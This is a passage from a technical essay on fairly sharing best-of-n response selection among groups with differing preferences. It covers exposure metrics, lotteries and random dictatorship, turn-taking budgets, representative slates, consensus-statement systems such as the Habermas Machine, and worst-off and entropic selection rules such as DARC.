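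So a score can be good enough to sort by and still be a bad basis for proportional shares. Pooled reward scores are worse in one respect, because their ratios are meaningless. If the short answer scores 1.41 and the detailed one 1.00, proportional exposure gives the short answer 58%. Adding 10 to both scores changes none of the reward model's predictions but reduces that share to 51%.

Turning the score gap back into a probability solves the scaling problem. In the running example it gives exactly 60/40, but only because everyone labelled equally many pairs and the pool has two kinds of answer. In the earlier example of unequal workloads, merit based on the pooled score would entitle the 40 fast annotators to two-thirds of the exposure. In the example with short, organised and rambling answers, it would give the organised answer more exposure than the short one, although most people prefer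 the short one.

Correcting the pooled score for bias is also only a partial solution. *The Impact of Group Membership Bias on the Quality and Fairness* (2023) models users who overrate one group's items by a constant factor, which a system can remove. The paper restricts this model to cases with an objective standard, such as college admissions, and excludes matters of personal preference, such as finding a roommate. A reward model that judges answers in African American Language less accurately may have an error to correct. A preference for short answers is more like a preference in roommates, so there is no objectively correct score to recover.

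For differences of taste, the better target is each group's share of the system's users, who may not be the annotators. If half the users want detail, a coin flip has a loss of 0, and matching the annotators' 60/40 split has a loss of 0.02. For factual accuracy and other qualities that all groups value, a minimum standard works better than a share, because a wrong answer doesn't help anyone, even at the length they prefer. Biega and colleagues' minimum quality for each ranking could serve as this standard, but quality would have to be measured without the system's own scores. They also suggest giving everyone equal attention when a developer suspects bias in a ranking but can't confidently correct it.

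Headcounts don't measure how much people care. In the Pell Grant example, a target based on group size would show the information only 20% of the time, even though always showing it would do the most good overall.

### Averages that cancel

Judging many selections together allows groups to take turns, but it also lets a system serve each group on the wrong questions. Diaz and colleagues measure exposure separately for each query because they worry that a system might otherwise make up an item's missing exposure on queries where the item doesn't belong. A best-of-n system could give the 40 people who like detail their two answers in five on simple questions, such as what time it is in Lisbon, and its overall loss would still be zero.

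Suppose 60% of prompts are about cooking and always get short answers, while 40% are about medicine and always get detailed ones. The overall exposure is (0.6, 0.4), which looks perfect, but the loss is 0.32 within cooking and 0.72 within medicine.

Park, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that opposite biases on different topics can nearly cancel out in an average. They studied a system that looks up documents and has a language model answer from them. Each question had two correct candidates, a man and a woman, and the right reply was "Both". They measured how much more often the system named only the man than only the woman. The difference averaged −0.04 percentage points over nine topics, but its absolute value averaged 1.75 points, because the system favoured men on some topics, such as actors and filmmakers, and women on others,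 such as human rights.

These disparities are small, and averages that ignore direction are always above zero in a finite sample, even for a fair system. But Park and colleagues chose topics where the direction was reproducible, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. When they adjusted the system's reranker separately for each topic, the average disparity on the test questions fell from 1.69 to 0.83 points. A single adjusted reranker for all topics left it at 1.75. A developer using best-of-n should likewise calculate exposure for each type of prompt, with enough prompts of each type to average over.

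### Fair exposure and the final text

Park and colleagues studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which a scorer selects documents and a language model then writes new text from them. Best-of-n selection has no writing step after the scorer's choice. Several 2026 studies measured whether fair exposure among the documents leads to fair text.

In Park and colleagues' tests, the gender that was favoured in retrieval often wasn't favoured in the answers. On one dataset, the woman's article was more likely to be among the retrieved documents in eight of the nine topics, yet the system favoured the man in four topics. Balancing the documents by gender increased the average disparity in the answers from 1.69 to 1.93 points. On a second dataset, balancing reduced it from 1.56 to 1.12, perhaps because it replaced documents that weren't about people.

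*Towards FairRAG* (Tikoo, 2026) found a closer connection. GPT-4o-mini had to name influential people in a field using only five retrieved biographies. With ordinary retrieval, women got 12.5% of the exposure and 13% of the citations. A ranker that steered towards equal exposure raised these figures to 52% and 63%, so citations rose with exposure, but by more. The share of biographies in the answers that were correctly cited from the documents fell from 86.5% to 61%. Adding randomness without a gender target gave women only 9% of the exposure. The study is small, with 80 trials per ranker, and its instructions largely confined the model to the documents. Park and colleagues' questions constrained the model less, which may explain why exposure was less predictive in their study.

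Dehghan and McDonald (2026), in *Who Benefits from RAG?*, measured accuracy instead. They asked two language models to write Wikipedia articles from titles and titles from articles, and grouped the subjects by traits such as popularity. Adding retrieved documents improved accuracy on average but usually widened the gap between groups. Groups with more exposure had more accurate answers in some cases and less accurate ones in others. Each correlation compares only four groups, so even a strong one could easily be chance, but the results give no reason to treat exposure as a substitute for measuring the accuracy of the answers.

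This gap mostly disappears when best-of-n selection sends its winner straight to a user, because the selected response is the final text. But responses of the same kind can still differ in quality. A system could meet its target for detailed answers by returning rambling ones, which the 40 people who like detail would rank well below the organised ones.

The gap returns in full with rejection sampling, because the retrained model may not reproduce the mix of responses the developer selected. In Falahati and colleagues' image experiment, the 30% preference nearly vanished, yet it would have looked exactly proportional if measured on the selections. A developer who uses rejection sampling therefore also has to measure exposure in the retrained model's outputs.

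## Sharing selection among groups: lotteries, quotas and turns

Exposure metrics measure how far a selector is from its target, but they don't show how to reach it. When two groups want opposite kinds of answer and the system returns only one, the groups can share the selections by lottery or by taking turns. Alternatively, the system can return several responses at once.

### A lottery with fixed odds

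Singh and Joachims find fair rankings by linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum under constraints that are also weighted sums. They let the system pick its ranking at random and solve for P_ij, the probability that item i appears at position j:

$$\max_P \sum_{i,j} u_i P_{ij} v_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i P_{ij}=1,\quad \sum_j P_{ij}=1,\quad 0\le P_{ij}\le 1,\quad \sum_{i,j} f_i P_{ij}\, g_j = h$$

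Here u_i is the usefulness of item i and v_j is the attention that position j gets. The first two constraints give every position one item and every item one position. The last constraint is for fairness. In it, f usually represents each item's group, g the importance of each position and h the target. A further step splits the solution into complete rankings that the system can draw from.

With one slot, only the first position matters and the further step disappears. Each candidate i has a single probability p_i of being returned. If D is the set of detailed answers and the minority's target is 40%, the program becomes

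$$\max_p \sum_i p_i u_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i = 1,\quad p_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_{i \in D} p_i = 0.4$$

In the running example, an answer's usefulness is the share of people who want that kind of answer, which is 0.6 for short answers and 0.4 for detailed ones. Without the last constraint, the system always returns a short answer and average satisfaction is 0.60. With the constraint, it returns a detailed answer 40% of the time, and average satisfaction falls to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

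If the pool contains several answers of each kind, the solution gives the whole 60% to the best short answer and the whole 40% to the best detailed one, so mediocre candidates never win. But if u comes from the pooled score, the majority's tastes still influence which detailed answer the minority gets. It would be better to choose that answer using the minority's group score.

A lottery also gives many people the wrong kind of answer. In the running example, 24% of requests come from someone who likes short answers and gets a detailed one, and another 24% come from someone who likes detail and gets a short one. The total mismatch is 48%, compared with 40% when every answer is short. As with win rates, mixing can't raise average satisfaction above that of the best single option. The lottery's advantage is that people who like detail get it two times in five instead of never. A selector with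 information about who is asking could avoid both kinds of mismatch, so a lottery makes most sense when the system has no information about the user.

Singh and Joachims suggest fixing the draw with a hash, a number computed from the user's identity, so that repeating a query gives the same ranking. For a chatbot, the hash should also depend on the prompt. Otherwise, 60% of the people who like detail could get short answers every time.

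Lotteries are much less suitable for questions of fact or safety. If 5% of annotators reward answers that repeat a medical myth, one user in twenty would receive the myth under a proportional lottery, whatever that user believes. The developer should therefore apply the previous section's minimum standard before the draw, using a separate test of accuracy and safety. If no detailed answer passes, the system can return a short one and make up the missed turn later.

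### Drawing a group and using its score

A simpler procedure, similar to the one Falahati and colleagues used in retraining, gives nearly the same odds. The system picks a group at random, with probability equal to its share of users, then runs best-of-n with that group's score. With four candidates from a base model that writes both styles equally often, it returns a short answer 59% of the time rather than 60%, because all four candidates are sometimes of the same kind. If only 1% of the base model's responses are detailed, even sixteen candidates rarely include a detailed one, and the system returns a detailed answer on about 6% of prompts.

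Voting theorists call the rule a random dictatorship when the system draws a person instead of a group. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that nobody can gain by lying under this rule, provided people's reports don't affect their chances of being drawn. A person's preferences matter only when the system draws that person, and an honest report then gets them the response they like best. The paper also shows that a single model can reproduce the lottery's average results, exactly or as closely as the developer likes, by varying its responses. The proofs cover choices between two responses and assume that each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features.

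Drawing a group weakens the protection against lying. Members of a group still share one score, which each of them could try to influence. If the developer estimates group sizes from the labels, people could also try to make their group look larger.

Other methods are more vulnerable. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that one dishonest labeller can almost completely ruin a method that maximises average reward, by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody really cares about. MaxMin can also be manipulated. Their method takes the median of the labellers' estimated tastes on each feature and, under some further assumptions, this removes most of the incentive to lie. But the median person in the running example wants a short answer, so this method would return one every time.

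It is unclear how much manipulation happens in practice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their labels. Paid contractors may not care enough to misreport their preferences, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

A bigger problem is that drawing a group ignores compromises. The table compares drawing a group with best-of-16 selection by a pooled score when the labels split 80/20. As before, rewards are assumed to be normally distributed, and the pooled score is assumed to average them. Each cell shows the majority's gain, then the minority's, in standard deviations.

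| Correlation between the two groups' rewards | Pooled score | Drawing a group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.77 / 1.77 | 1.77 / 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 / 1.16 | 1.59 / 1.06 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.71 / 0.43 | 1.41 / 0.35 |
| −0.5 | 1.71 / −0.49 | 1.24 / −0.35 |
| −1 (opposed) | 1.77 / −1.77 | 1.06 / −1.06 |

When the correlation between the groups' preferences is 0.5 or 0, drawing a group leaves both groups worse off than pooled selection does. Pooled selection can find a response that both like, whereas each draw uses only one group's preferences. The draw helps the minority only when its preferences conflict so strongly with the majority's that pooled selection would harm it, and even then the draw only reduces the harm. Real pooled models will miss some of these compromises, but a developer should still check how strongly the groups disagree before replacing a pooled score with a draw.

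Like any target based on group size, the draw also doesn't account for how much people care. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a random dictatorship can do arbitrarily badly on average welfare when a small group cares strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. But the losses were limited in their four datasets of real choices.

Wojtowicz and colleagues used the choices of 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset to compare several rules with picking between two responses at random. Random dictatorship left some annotators worse off than random picking did, as did pooled training and a rule that maximised average welfare. The researchers then maximised average welfare while keeping everyone above a chosen floor, which amounts to giving extra weight to people who would otherwise fall below it. This lowered the average, mostly because protecting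 a few people reduced the welfare of the rest. The method also requires an estimate of each person's preferences.

### Adding randomness to the pooled score

A developer might hope to get the same effect more cheaply by making the usual selection less strict. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a rule that draws n candidates and returns candidate i with probability

$$\frac{e^{r_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\lambda}}$$

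where r_i is its score and λ is a temperature. When λ is close to 0, this is ordinary best-of-n selection, and when λ is very large, it picks among the candidates at random. The paper's aim is to control how far selection moves the output from the base model, not to share selections among groups.

Soft best-of-n shares selections among groups proportionally in one special case. If the pool has one short answer and one detailed answer, the score gap is 0.41 and λ is 1, the rule returns the short answer 60% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove more generally that if a pooled model chooses between two responses with the probabilities it has learned, people fare on average as if the system had drawn a random annotator and followed that person's choice. This assumes that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use. Much of the one-sidedness therefore comes from always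 choosing the response with the top score.

In a larger pool of candidates, however, the result also depends on what the base model writes. As the pool grows, the probability of returning a response x approaches a value proportional to its probability under the base model times e^(r(x)/λ). Group size affects the result only through the score r(x). The table shows how often each rule returns a short answer in the running example, assuming a large pool for soft best-of-n and sixteen candidates for the group draw.

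| How often the base model writes short answers | Soft best-of-n, λ = 1 | Soft best-of-n, λ = 0.1 | Drawing a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 27% | 94% | 58% |
| 50% | 60% | 98% | 60% |
| 90% | 93% | 99.8% | 67% |

The added randomness also weakens selection for qualities that everyone values. If accuracy and organisation add a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 to each score, soft best-of-n with λ = 1 raises their contribution by at most about 1 on average, compared with 1.77 for ordinary best-of-16. If the system draws a group instead, that group gets the full benefit of selection.

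Nash learning also produces a lottery when majorities form a cycle, and the odds can look proportional to the groups' sizes. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) describes three groups that each care about only one comparison. The first prefers b to a, the second a to c, and the third c to b. If the groups make up 30%, 35% and 35% of people, the solution returns a 35% of the time, b 35% and c 30%. In the running example, which has no cycle, the short answer would still win every time.

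### Inferring group shares without labels

Drawing a group by lottery requires knowing the groups and their sizes. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this requirement by using only pooled comparisons to infer how many people could have each response as their favourite.

They ask for four properties. Moving a response up in people's rankings should never make the system return it less often. If everyone prefers one response to another, the system should favour the first. Each response should get at least some fraction of its fair share, which is the share of people who rank it first. Finally, a group's size should limit how much it can gain by misreporting its preferences. Pooled reward models and Nash learning both fail the last two properties, since a slim majority can win every selection.

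Pairwise comparisons can't reveal the exact shares. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair then splits 50/50, and b is nobody's favourite. If half instead rank them b, a, c and the other half c, a, b, every pair still splits 50/50, but b is the favourite of half the annotators.

Comparisons do set an upper limit, however. Everyone whose favourite is response i will choose it over every rival, so its share of first choices can't exceed its worst result against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this worst result u_i and return each response with probability

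$$\frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the earlier example, the worst results for the short, organised and rambling answers are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. The method therefore returns the short answer 60% of the time and the organised one 40%, although pooled training gives the organised answer the highest score. Under the Borda count, the majority could win if 21 people pretended to prefer the rambling answer to the organised one. Here the same misreporting would backfire, reducing the short answer's share from 60% to about 50%.

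Kim and colleagues compared their method with RLHF on film rankings and with DPO on language models. Their method includes a setting that trades proportionality for a higher win rate, and the results here use its most proportional value. Each cell shows the win rate, then the percentage of its fair share that the worst-served group received.

| Test | RLHF or DPO | Proportional method |
|---|---|---|
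| Choosing among 20 films | 78% / 0% | 60% / 49% |
| Invented colour preferences | 86% / 0% | 62% / 9% |
| Responses at different levels of expertise | 77% / 13% | 76% / 14% |
| Responses in different styles | 85% / 38% | 84% / 50% |

The method clearly works on the films, though it greatly lowers the win rate. The evidence from language models is weaker. The method made almost no difference on expertise, and the worst-served group on invented colours still got less than a tenth of its fair share. Kim and colleagues suggest that GPT-4.1, which sorted the written responses into groups, made errors that obscured the effect in the last two tests.

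Best-of-n pools often contain near-copies, and applying the formula to them directly would also favor the kind of answer with the most copies. Suppose a pool has thirteen nearly identical short answers and three nearly identical detailed ones. People split about evenly between copies, so each short answer's worst result is 0.5, while each detailed answer's is 0.4. The system would return a short answer 84% of the time, mostly because the base model wrote so many of them. The developer would have to merge near-copies before calculating the probabilities. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) avoids this problem by having a jury of personal reward models vote on the candidates under a rule whose result doesn't change when someone adds a copy.

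In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) also work without labels. They train a small set of reward models, with weights that reflect how annotators divide. If 60% of annotators prefer one response to another, reward models with about 60% of the total weight should score it higher. A developer can train a language model on each reward and draw one of these language models for each request. The developer could similarly draw a reward model and use it for best-of-n selection. The reward models need not correspond to real groups, because many different populations could have produced the same comparisons.

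Halpern and colleagues also show how to remove reward models that disagree with people unusually often without losing much accuracy about how people's preferences split overall. This could filter out extreme views, but also those of an ordinary minority. If the developer drops every reward model that disagrees with people more than five times as often as the best one does, a group with completely opposed tastes would lose its model if it made up less than a sixth of the population. A rare preference isn't necessarily harmful, so this filter can't replace a separate test of accuracy and safety.

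### Taking turns

If a group makes up a quarter of the population, a lottery over twelve prompts gives it fewer than three selections about 39% of the time, while taking turns can guarantee it three.

Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026), in *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, consider a developer who selects one response to each prompt, for instance as training data. In their example, half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. Picking the most popular response every time would satisfy the same half on every prompt. A proportional sequence of six selections would include three concise responses, two detailed ones and one cautious one.

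Their rule also covers groups that agree on only some prompts. If a group makes up a share s of the annotators and its members agree on k prompts, then on at least sk prompts, rounded down, the winner must be acceptable to at least one member. For example, if a quarter of the annotators agree on twelve prompts, this must happen on at least three. This protection is fairly weak, since a different member could be satisfied each time. The stronger requirement that the same member accept all of these winners is sometimes impossible to meet.

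A rule's guarantees depend on which responses count as acceptable and how much information about future prompts is available. The table assumes that people find their top-ranked responses acceptable, down to some cutoff, and that the rule must be fair for every possible cutoff.

| Protected groups | Cutoff | What the rule must know |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on some prompts | Same for everyone on every prompt | All rankings in advance |
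| Agree on some prompts | Same for everyone, can change between prompts | No rule can always guarantee it |
| Agree on every prompt | Same for everyone, can change between prompts | The number of prompts |
| Rank the same set of responses on top, on every prompt | Same for everyone, can change between prompts | Nothing about the future |
| Agree on some prompts | Separate for each person and prompt | The number of prompts, if at most three responses are anyone's first choice on each prompt |

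The number of prompts affects which responses should win. If four people have different favourites but share a second choice, two prompts will leave at least two of them without their favourite. Those people make up half the group, so if everyone's top two responses are acceptable, the shared second choice has to win once. With four prompts, each person is owed a win for their favourite, which leaves no room for the second choice. A rule that doesn't know whether there will be two prompts or four can't satisfy both requirements.

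The rule in the table's last row gives everyone an equal budget, and the budgets add up to the number of prompts. For each prompt, the rule returns the response whose supporters, the people who rank it first, have the largest combined budget left, then deducts one unit from that combined budget. In the example with six prompts, the three groups start with 3, 2 and 1 units. If ties go to the larger group, the winners are concise, concise, detailed, concise, detailed and cautious. People can try to cheat by naming a different first choice when their real favourite would win anyway, to save their budget for later prompts.

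When there are four or more first choices, a group may fall short of its entitlement. Hazon and colleagues prove that with sixteen first choices the shortfall is at most five selections, regardless of the number of prompts. A shortfall of that size hardly matters across a thousand prompts, but across ten it could leave a small group with no selections.

Sharing fairly throughout a sequence of prompts is also harder than getting the right total. In the example with groups of a half, a third and a sixth, a rule that was fair over every run of consecutive prompts would have to return a concise response at least once in every two prompts, a detailed one once in every three and a cautious one once in every six. If a cautious response wins in the middle of the sequence, the responses just before and after it must both be concise. That leaves no detailed response in those three prompts, so the requirements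 conflict. A version of the budget rule that adds a little to people's budgets before each prompt comes within one selection of these targets. When there are only two first choices, as in the running example, it meets them exactly.

Keeping a separate budget for each topic would stop a group from getting all its turns on trivial questions. A chatbot would also have to track turns separately for each user, because if it shared them across all requests, someone who likes detail could happen to ask all their questions on the majority's turns. But a system that records each user's requests could use them to learn what that user likes, which would be better than making them wait for a turn. Turns therefore seem best suited to rejection sampling, where no particular user is waiting for each response, although the retrained model may not preserve the mix.

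### Returning several responses

If the system can show more than one response, the groups may not have to take turns. In the running example, showing a short answer and a detailed one side by side would give everybody the kind they want. Users would have more to read, though, and this doesn't help when a program or a training set needs a single response.

*Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (Kraiczy, Milli and colleagues, 2026) defines when a slate, a set of k responses shown together, represents a population. Suppose a group makes up at least ℓ/k of the population, and all its members would give some response outside the slate a reward of at least t. The slate must then contain at least ℓ responses that each get a reward of t or more from at least one member of the group. Larger groups are therefore entitled to more responses, and groups whose members have similar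 tastes are entitled to responses with higher rewards.

A budget rule meets this standard. Each of the N people starts with one unit, and each of the k places on the slate requires N/k units. The rule starts with a very high reward threshold and gradually lowers it. As soon as the people for whom a response meets the threshold have N/k units left between them, they spend those units to add the response to the slate. For a slate of five in the running example, each place requires 20 units, so the 60 people who like short answers fill three places and the 40 who like detail fill two.

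Smaller slates encourage compromise. Suppose the pool also includes the combined answer from the earlier example, which both groups value at 0.9, where their favourite is worth 1. With two places, each costs 50 units. The majority buys a short answer and has 10 units left, while the minority's 40 units aren't enough for a detailed one. When the threshold falls to 0.9, everyone accepts the combined answer, and the two groups' remaining 50 units pay for it. Instead of its favourite, the minority gets an answer it likes almost as much.

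Kraiczy and colleagues designed the rule for a system in which language models imitate individual people's views and another model combines a few of these into an answer. A random sample of people can stand in for a large population if the guarantee allows some slack in group size and reward. Their formula implies that about 16,000 people are enough to represent 8 billion, with a slate of ten and three percentage points of slack in group size. The paper gives 9,000, which matches a slack of four points.

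They tested slates of three to ten responses on political questions and on personal dilemmas from Reddit. To save computation, their system predicted what each simulated person would say and generated only the selected responses. It met the standard more often than random selection or a common clustering method at every slate size, though its success rate fell as slates grew. They suspect that larger slates have to represent smaller groups, which makes prediction errors matter more. When the system generated every response before choosing, it always met the standard. The tests measured how well the slates represented the simulated people, so they don't show whether real people would feel represented.

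When the slate has only one place, filling it uses everyone's entire budget. The rule therefore can't select a response until one meets the threshold for every person, so it returns the response with the highest minimum reward across all people. In the example, that is the combined answer, which neither a lottery between the groups' favourites nor taking turns would return.

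## Scoring each group separately: consensus statements, worst-off rules and juries

A selector can deliberately choose a compromise, such as the combined answer, only if it has an estimate of how much each group likes each candidate. A pooled score doesn't provide this. Several systems still use best-of-n selection but score each candidate separately for each person, or for each quality, such as conciseness. An explicit rule then combines the scores, and the developer can inspect and change that rule without retraining anything.

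### Consensus statements

*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, built at DeepMind. People in the UK, in groups of four or five, each wrote a paragraph on a political question, such as whether to lower speed limits. A 70-billion-parameter language model generated 16 statements from these paragraphs that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how strongly each member would agree with each statement, and the group saw the statement with the best combined score.

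The reward model takes as input the question, a statement and a paragraph in which one group member describes their own views, so the same statement gets a different score for each member. Because of these paragraphs, the system doesn't need group labels or a history of anyone's choices.

To combine the scores, Bakker and colleagues used a family of welfare functions:

$$W_\alpha=\Big(\frac{u_1^{1-\alpha}+u_2^{1-\alpha}+\dots+u_N^{1-\alpha}}{N}\Big)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$$

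N is the number of people, u_1 to u_N are their predicted agreement scores, and α sets how much the rule favours people with low scores. When α = 0, the formula gives the average score. As α approaches 1, it ranks statements by the product of everyone's scores, and as α grows without limit, only the lowest score counts.

Suppose an uneven response is worth 1.0 to 60% of people and 0.5 to the rest, while an even response is worth 0.7 to everyone. The uneven response wins at α = 0, 1 and 2, but the even response wins at α = 3 and under the worst-off rule.

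The main tests used the average. Participants rated their agreement with each statement on a seven-point scale, and groups preferred the system's statements to those of an ordinary prompted language model more than 70% of the time. Much of that advantage came from fine-tuning the model that wrote the statements. The effect of selection is clearer on questions that had divided the group, where at least one of the system's two statements won everyone's agreement 40.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% when the same fine-tuned model wrote two statements without selection.

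The system also generated some statements without using one or two members' paragraphs, and nobody in the group knew whose were missing. On a seven-point scale, the excluded members rated their agreement 0.47 points lower than the others did, but they rated the quality of the writing about the same. This is direct evidence from real people that leaving members out lowers their agreement, though the effect is modest. The result doesn't separate the effect of writing the statements from the effect of selecting among them.

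### Why the worst-off rule made no difference

In a separate experiment, Bakker and colleagues compared selection by the average, the product and the lowest score (the worst-off rule). The rules produced no reliable differences in the average or lowest rating in each group. In the only comparison that differed clearly from chance, the average rule did better than the worst-off rule for the least satisfied member, the opposite of what the worst-off rule is meant to achieve.

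They attribute this to selection by the average, which had already raised the lowest rating and left little for the other rules to improve. In one of their examples, four people discussed whether to ban smoking in the home, and only one wanted a ban. The selected statement supported a ban in public places but not at home. Two people strongly agreed with it, one somewhat agreed, and the supporter of the ban somewhat disagreed. Two comparison models wrote statements that supported at least a partial ban at home, and at least one person disagreed with each of them more firmly than that. Both the average and the worst-off rule would pick the selected statement over these two, so the person who wanted the ban would lose under either rule.

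The scores may also have been unsuitable. Suppose Ana's scores for statements A and B are 3 and 1, and Ben's are 2 and 3. The worst-off rule picks A, whose lowest score is 2. Adding 10 to both of Ana's scores changes none of the reward model's predictions about her choices, but the rule now picks B, because Ben's score is the lower one for both statements and he prefers B. The average rule picks A in both cases.

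The training data consisted of pairs of statements rated by the same person. Such pairs show which statement one person prefers, but they don't determine whether that person's scores are generally higher or lower than another's. Bakker and colleagues assumed that scores were comparable between people. If they weren't, the worst-off rule may often have favored whoever had the lowest scores overall.

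### The Habermas Machine

Many of the same researchers later avoided this problem by using rankings. Adding 10 to all of Ana's scores would leave her ranking unchanged. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, whose reward model predicts how each member would rank the statements. A voting rule then picks the winner.

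Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, give two reasons for the change. They question whether the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and they worry that people could exaggerate theirs to gain influence.

*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) describes the procedure, which has two levels of voting. The system samples 16 statements, holds a simulated election and keeps the winner. It does this four times, and the actual members then rank the four winners. Both levels use the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by majority vote. A statement that beats all the others wins. If the majorities form a cycle, the method in effect sets aside the narrowest victories until one statement is unbeaten. Adding a near-copy of a statement doesn't split its support.

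To compare the system with people, the researchers paid one member of each of 75 groups a bonus for writing statements that the group liked. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. The machine's statements were longer (126 words against 105), but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The 2026 paper reports that the simulated election contributed more to people's agreement than any other part of the system.

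The researchers also measured how much weight the statements gave to minority views. They used a language model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "agree" to "disagree", then estimated what mix of majority and minority opinions best matched each statement. The minority made up 29% of a group on average, and the initial statements gave its opinions a weight of 0.29. Members then criticized the winning statement and the system revised it, which raised the minority's weight to 0.36. People preferred the revised statements to the initial ones in about two-thirds of cases.

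Majority voting alone can't explain this proportional weight. In the running example, the Schulze method would return a short answer every time. The weight more likely arose because the language model had received everybody's opinion, so most of the candidates were already compromises. Giving a minority partial weight is possible in a political statement but not in a choice between a short answer and a detailed one.

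The measure is also fairly rough, since the positions it assigned to people's written opinions correlated at only 0.64 with their own ratings. Having a fair share of the text didn't protect minority positions from losing supporters. The initial majority grew in 29–32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20–26%.

The 2026 paper suggests that a developer could change the voting rule to amplify minority voices. Changing the rule may do little if no candidate expresses what the minority wants. *Habermolt* (2026), a later system, lets each user's AI agent add a statement when the agent judges that an important position is missing. The agents then rank all the statements, and the Schulze method picks one.

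### Maximising the lowest score

In *Group Robust Best-of-K Decoding of Language Models for Pluralistic Alignment*, Yoon, Bankes and colleagues (2024) apply a worst-off rule to best-of-n selection, which they call best-of-K. Several reward models score each candidate, and the system returns the candidate with the highest minimum score. A response that scores 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 would lose to one that scores 0.5 on all three.

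Despite its name, the method scores responses on criteria such as harmlessness, helpfulness and conciseness, rather than separately for each annotator group. Yoon and colleagues chose this approach because a developer often doesn't know how much each user cares about each criterion. If a user's satisfaction is a weighted average of these scores, it can't fall below the lowest one, so raising the lowest score raises the minimum satisfaction guaranteed to every possible user.

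That guarantee may protect people who don't exist, such as a user who cares about conciseness and nothing else. It also excludes people who dislike one of the criteria, such as the 40 people in the running example who want detailed answers. They would prefer a lower score for conciseness, so a rule that requires conciseness works against them. *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* (Son, Bankes and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach from choosing among finished responses to guiding the model as it writes, again with several objectives in place of groups.

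A developer could instead use group scores to select responses, with the same goal as MaxMin training. The table below gives estimates for best-of-16, again assuming normally distributed rewards. The pooled column lists the majority's gain, then the minority's, in standard deviations. Under the worst-off rule, both groups gain the same amount on average.

| Correlation between the two groups' rewards | Pooled score, labels split 80/20 | Worst-off rule, each group |
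|---|---|---|
| 1 (identical) | 1.77 / 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 0.5 | 1.73 / 1.16 | 1.46 |
| 0 (independent) | 1.71 / 0.43 | 1.13 |
| −0.5 | 1.71 / −0.49 | 0.73 |
| −1 (opposed) | 1.77 / −1.77 | 0 |

The worst-off rule serves the minority much better than pooled selection does and, unlike a lottery between groups, favors responses that both groups like. When the groups' preferences are completely opposed, it returns the most neutral candidate, and neither group gains anything from the extra computation.

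With independent preferences, this lowers each majority member's satisfaction by 0.58 compared with pooled selection and raises each minority member's by 0.70. Average satisfaction falls because the majority is four times as large.

The rule also ignores group sizes, so the figures would be the same if the minority were 1% of the population. A very small group would have as much influence as everyone else combined, even though its score would probably be the least accurate. A developer would have to decide which groups are large enough to count, and each added group makes it harder for a candidate to get a high minimum score.

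### DARC

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, propose a rule between the average and the minimum. Suppose several people rate each candidate. Mean best-of-K, their baseline, returns the candidate with the highest average rating. DARC returns the one with the highest entropic value:

$$V_\beta=-\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-\beta R}\right]$$

R is the rating from a randomly chosen person, and β controls how cautious the rule is. The exponential makes low ratings count for more than high ones. The value is close to the average rating when β is near 0 and close to the lowest rating when β is very large.

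How much this protects a minority depends on the minority's size. With β = 5, a response worth 0.6 to everyone beats one worth 1.0 to 95% of people and 0 to the other 5%, because the uneven response has a value of about 0.58. If the uneven response is worth 0 to only 1% of people, its value is about 0.82 and it wins.

A variant, DARC-ε, first finds every candidate whose entropic value is within ε of the best. From those, it returns the one with the smallest standard deviation between raters. Zou and colleagues used separate sets of raters to select responses and to judge them. These are the results for the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement:

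| Selection rule | Average rating | Standard deviation between raters | Average for the worst tenth of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean best-of-K | 7.62 | 1.00 | 6.10 |
| DARC | 8.18 | 0.74 | 7.43 |
| DARC-ε | 8.34 | 0.65 | 7.60 |

On these prompts, DARC-ε beat the baseline 51 times, tied 45 and lost 4. Its average advantage was 1.04 points, compared with 0.13 on the fifth of prompts with the least disagreement.

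The higher averages are surprising. All the rules chose from the same candidates, so if the baseline had used the true average ratings, no other rule could have achieved a higher average. It must therefore have picked some overrated candidates. In Zou and colleagues' theory, an average is harder to estimate when ratings vary widely, so avoiding disputed candidates also avoids some overrated ones.

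In automated tests, where reward models replaced the human raters, DARC lowered the average score as expected. For one language model, the average fell from 5.79 to 5.32 on the most disputed prompts. The human results are good evidence that DARC makes selection more reliable, but weaker evidence that it helps minorities, because the last column of the table covers the prompts with the worst results and doesn't show how the least satisfied people fared.

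### Why penalising disagreement can hurt a minority

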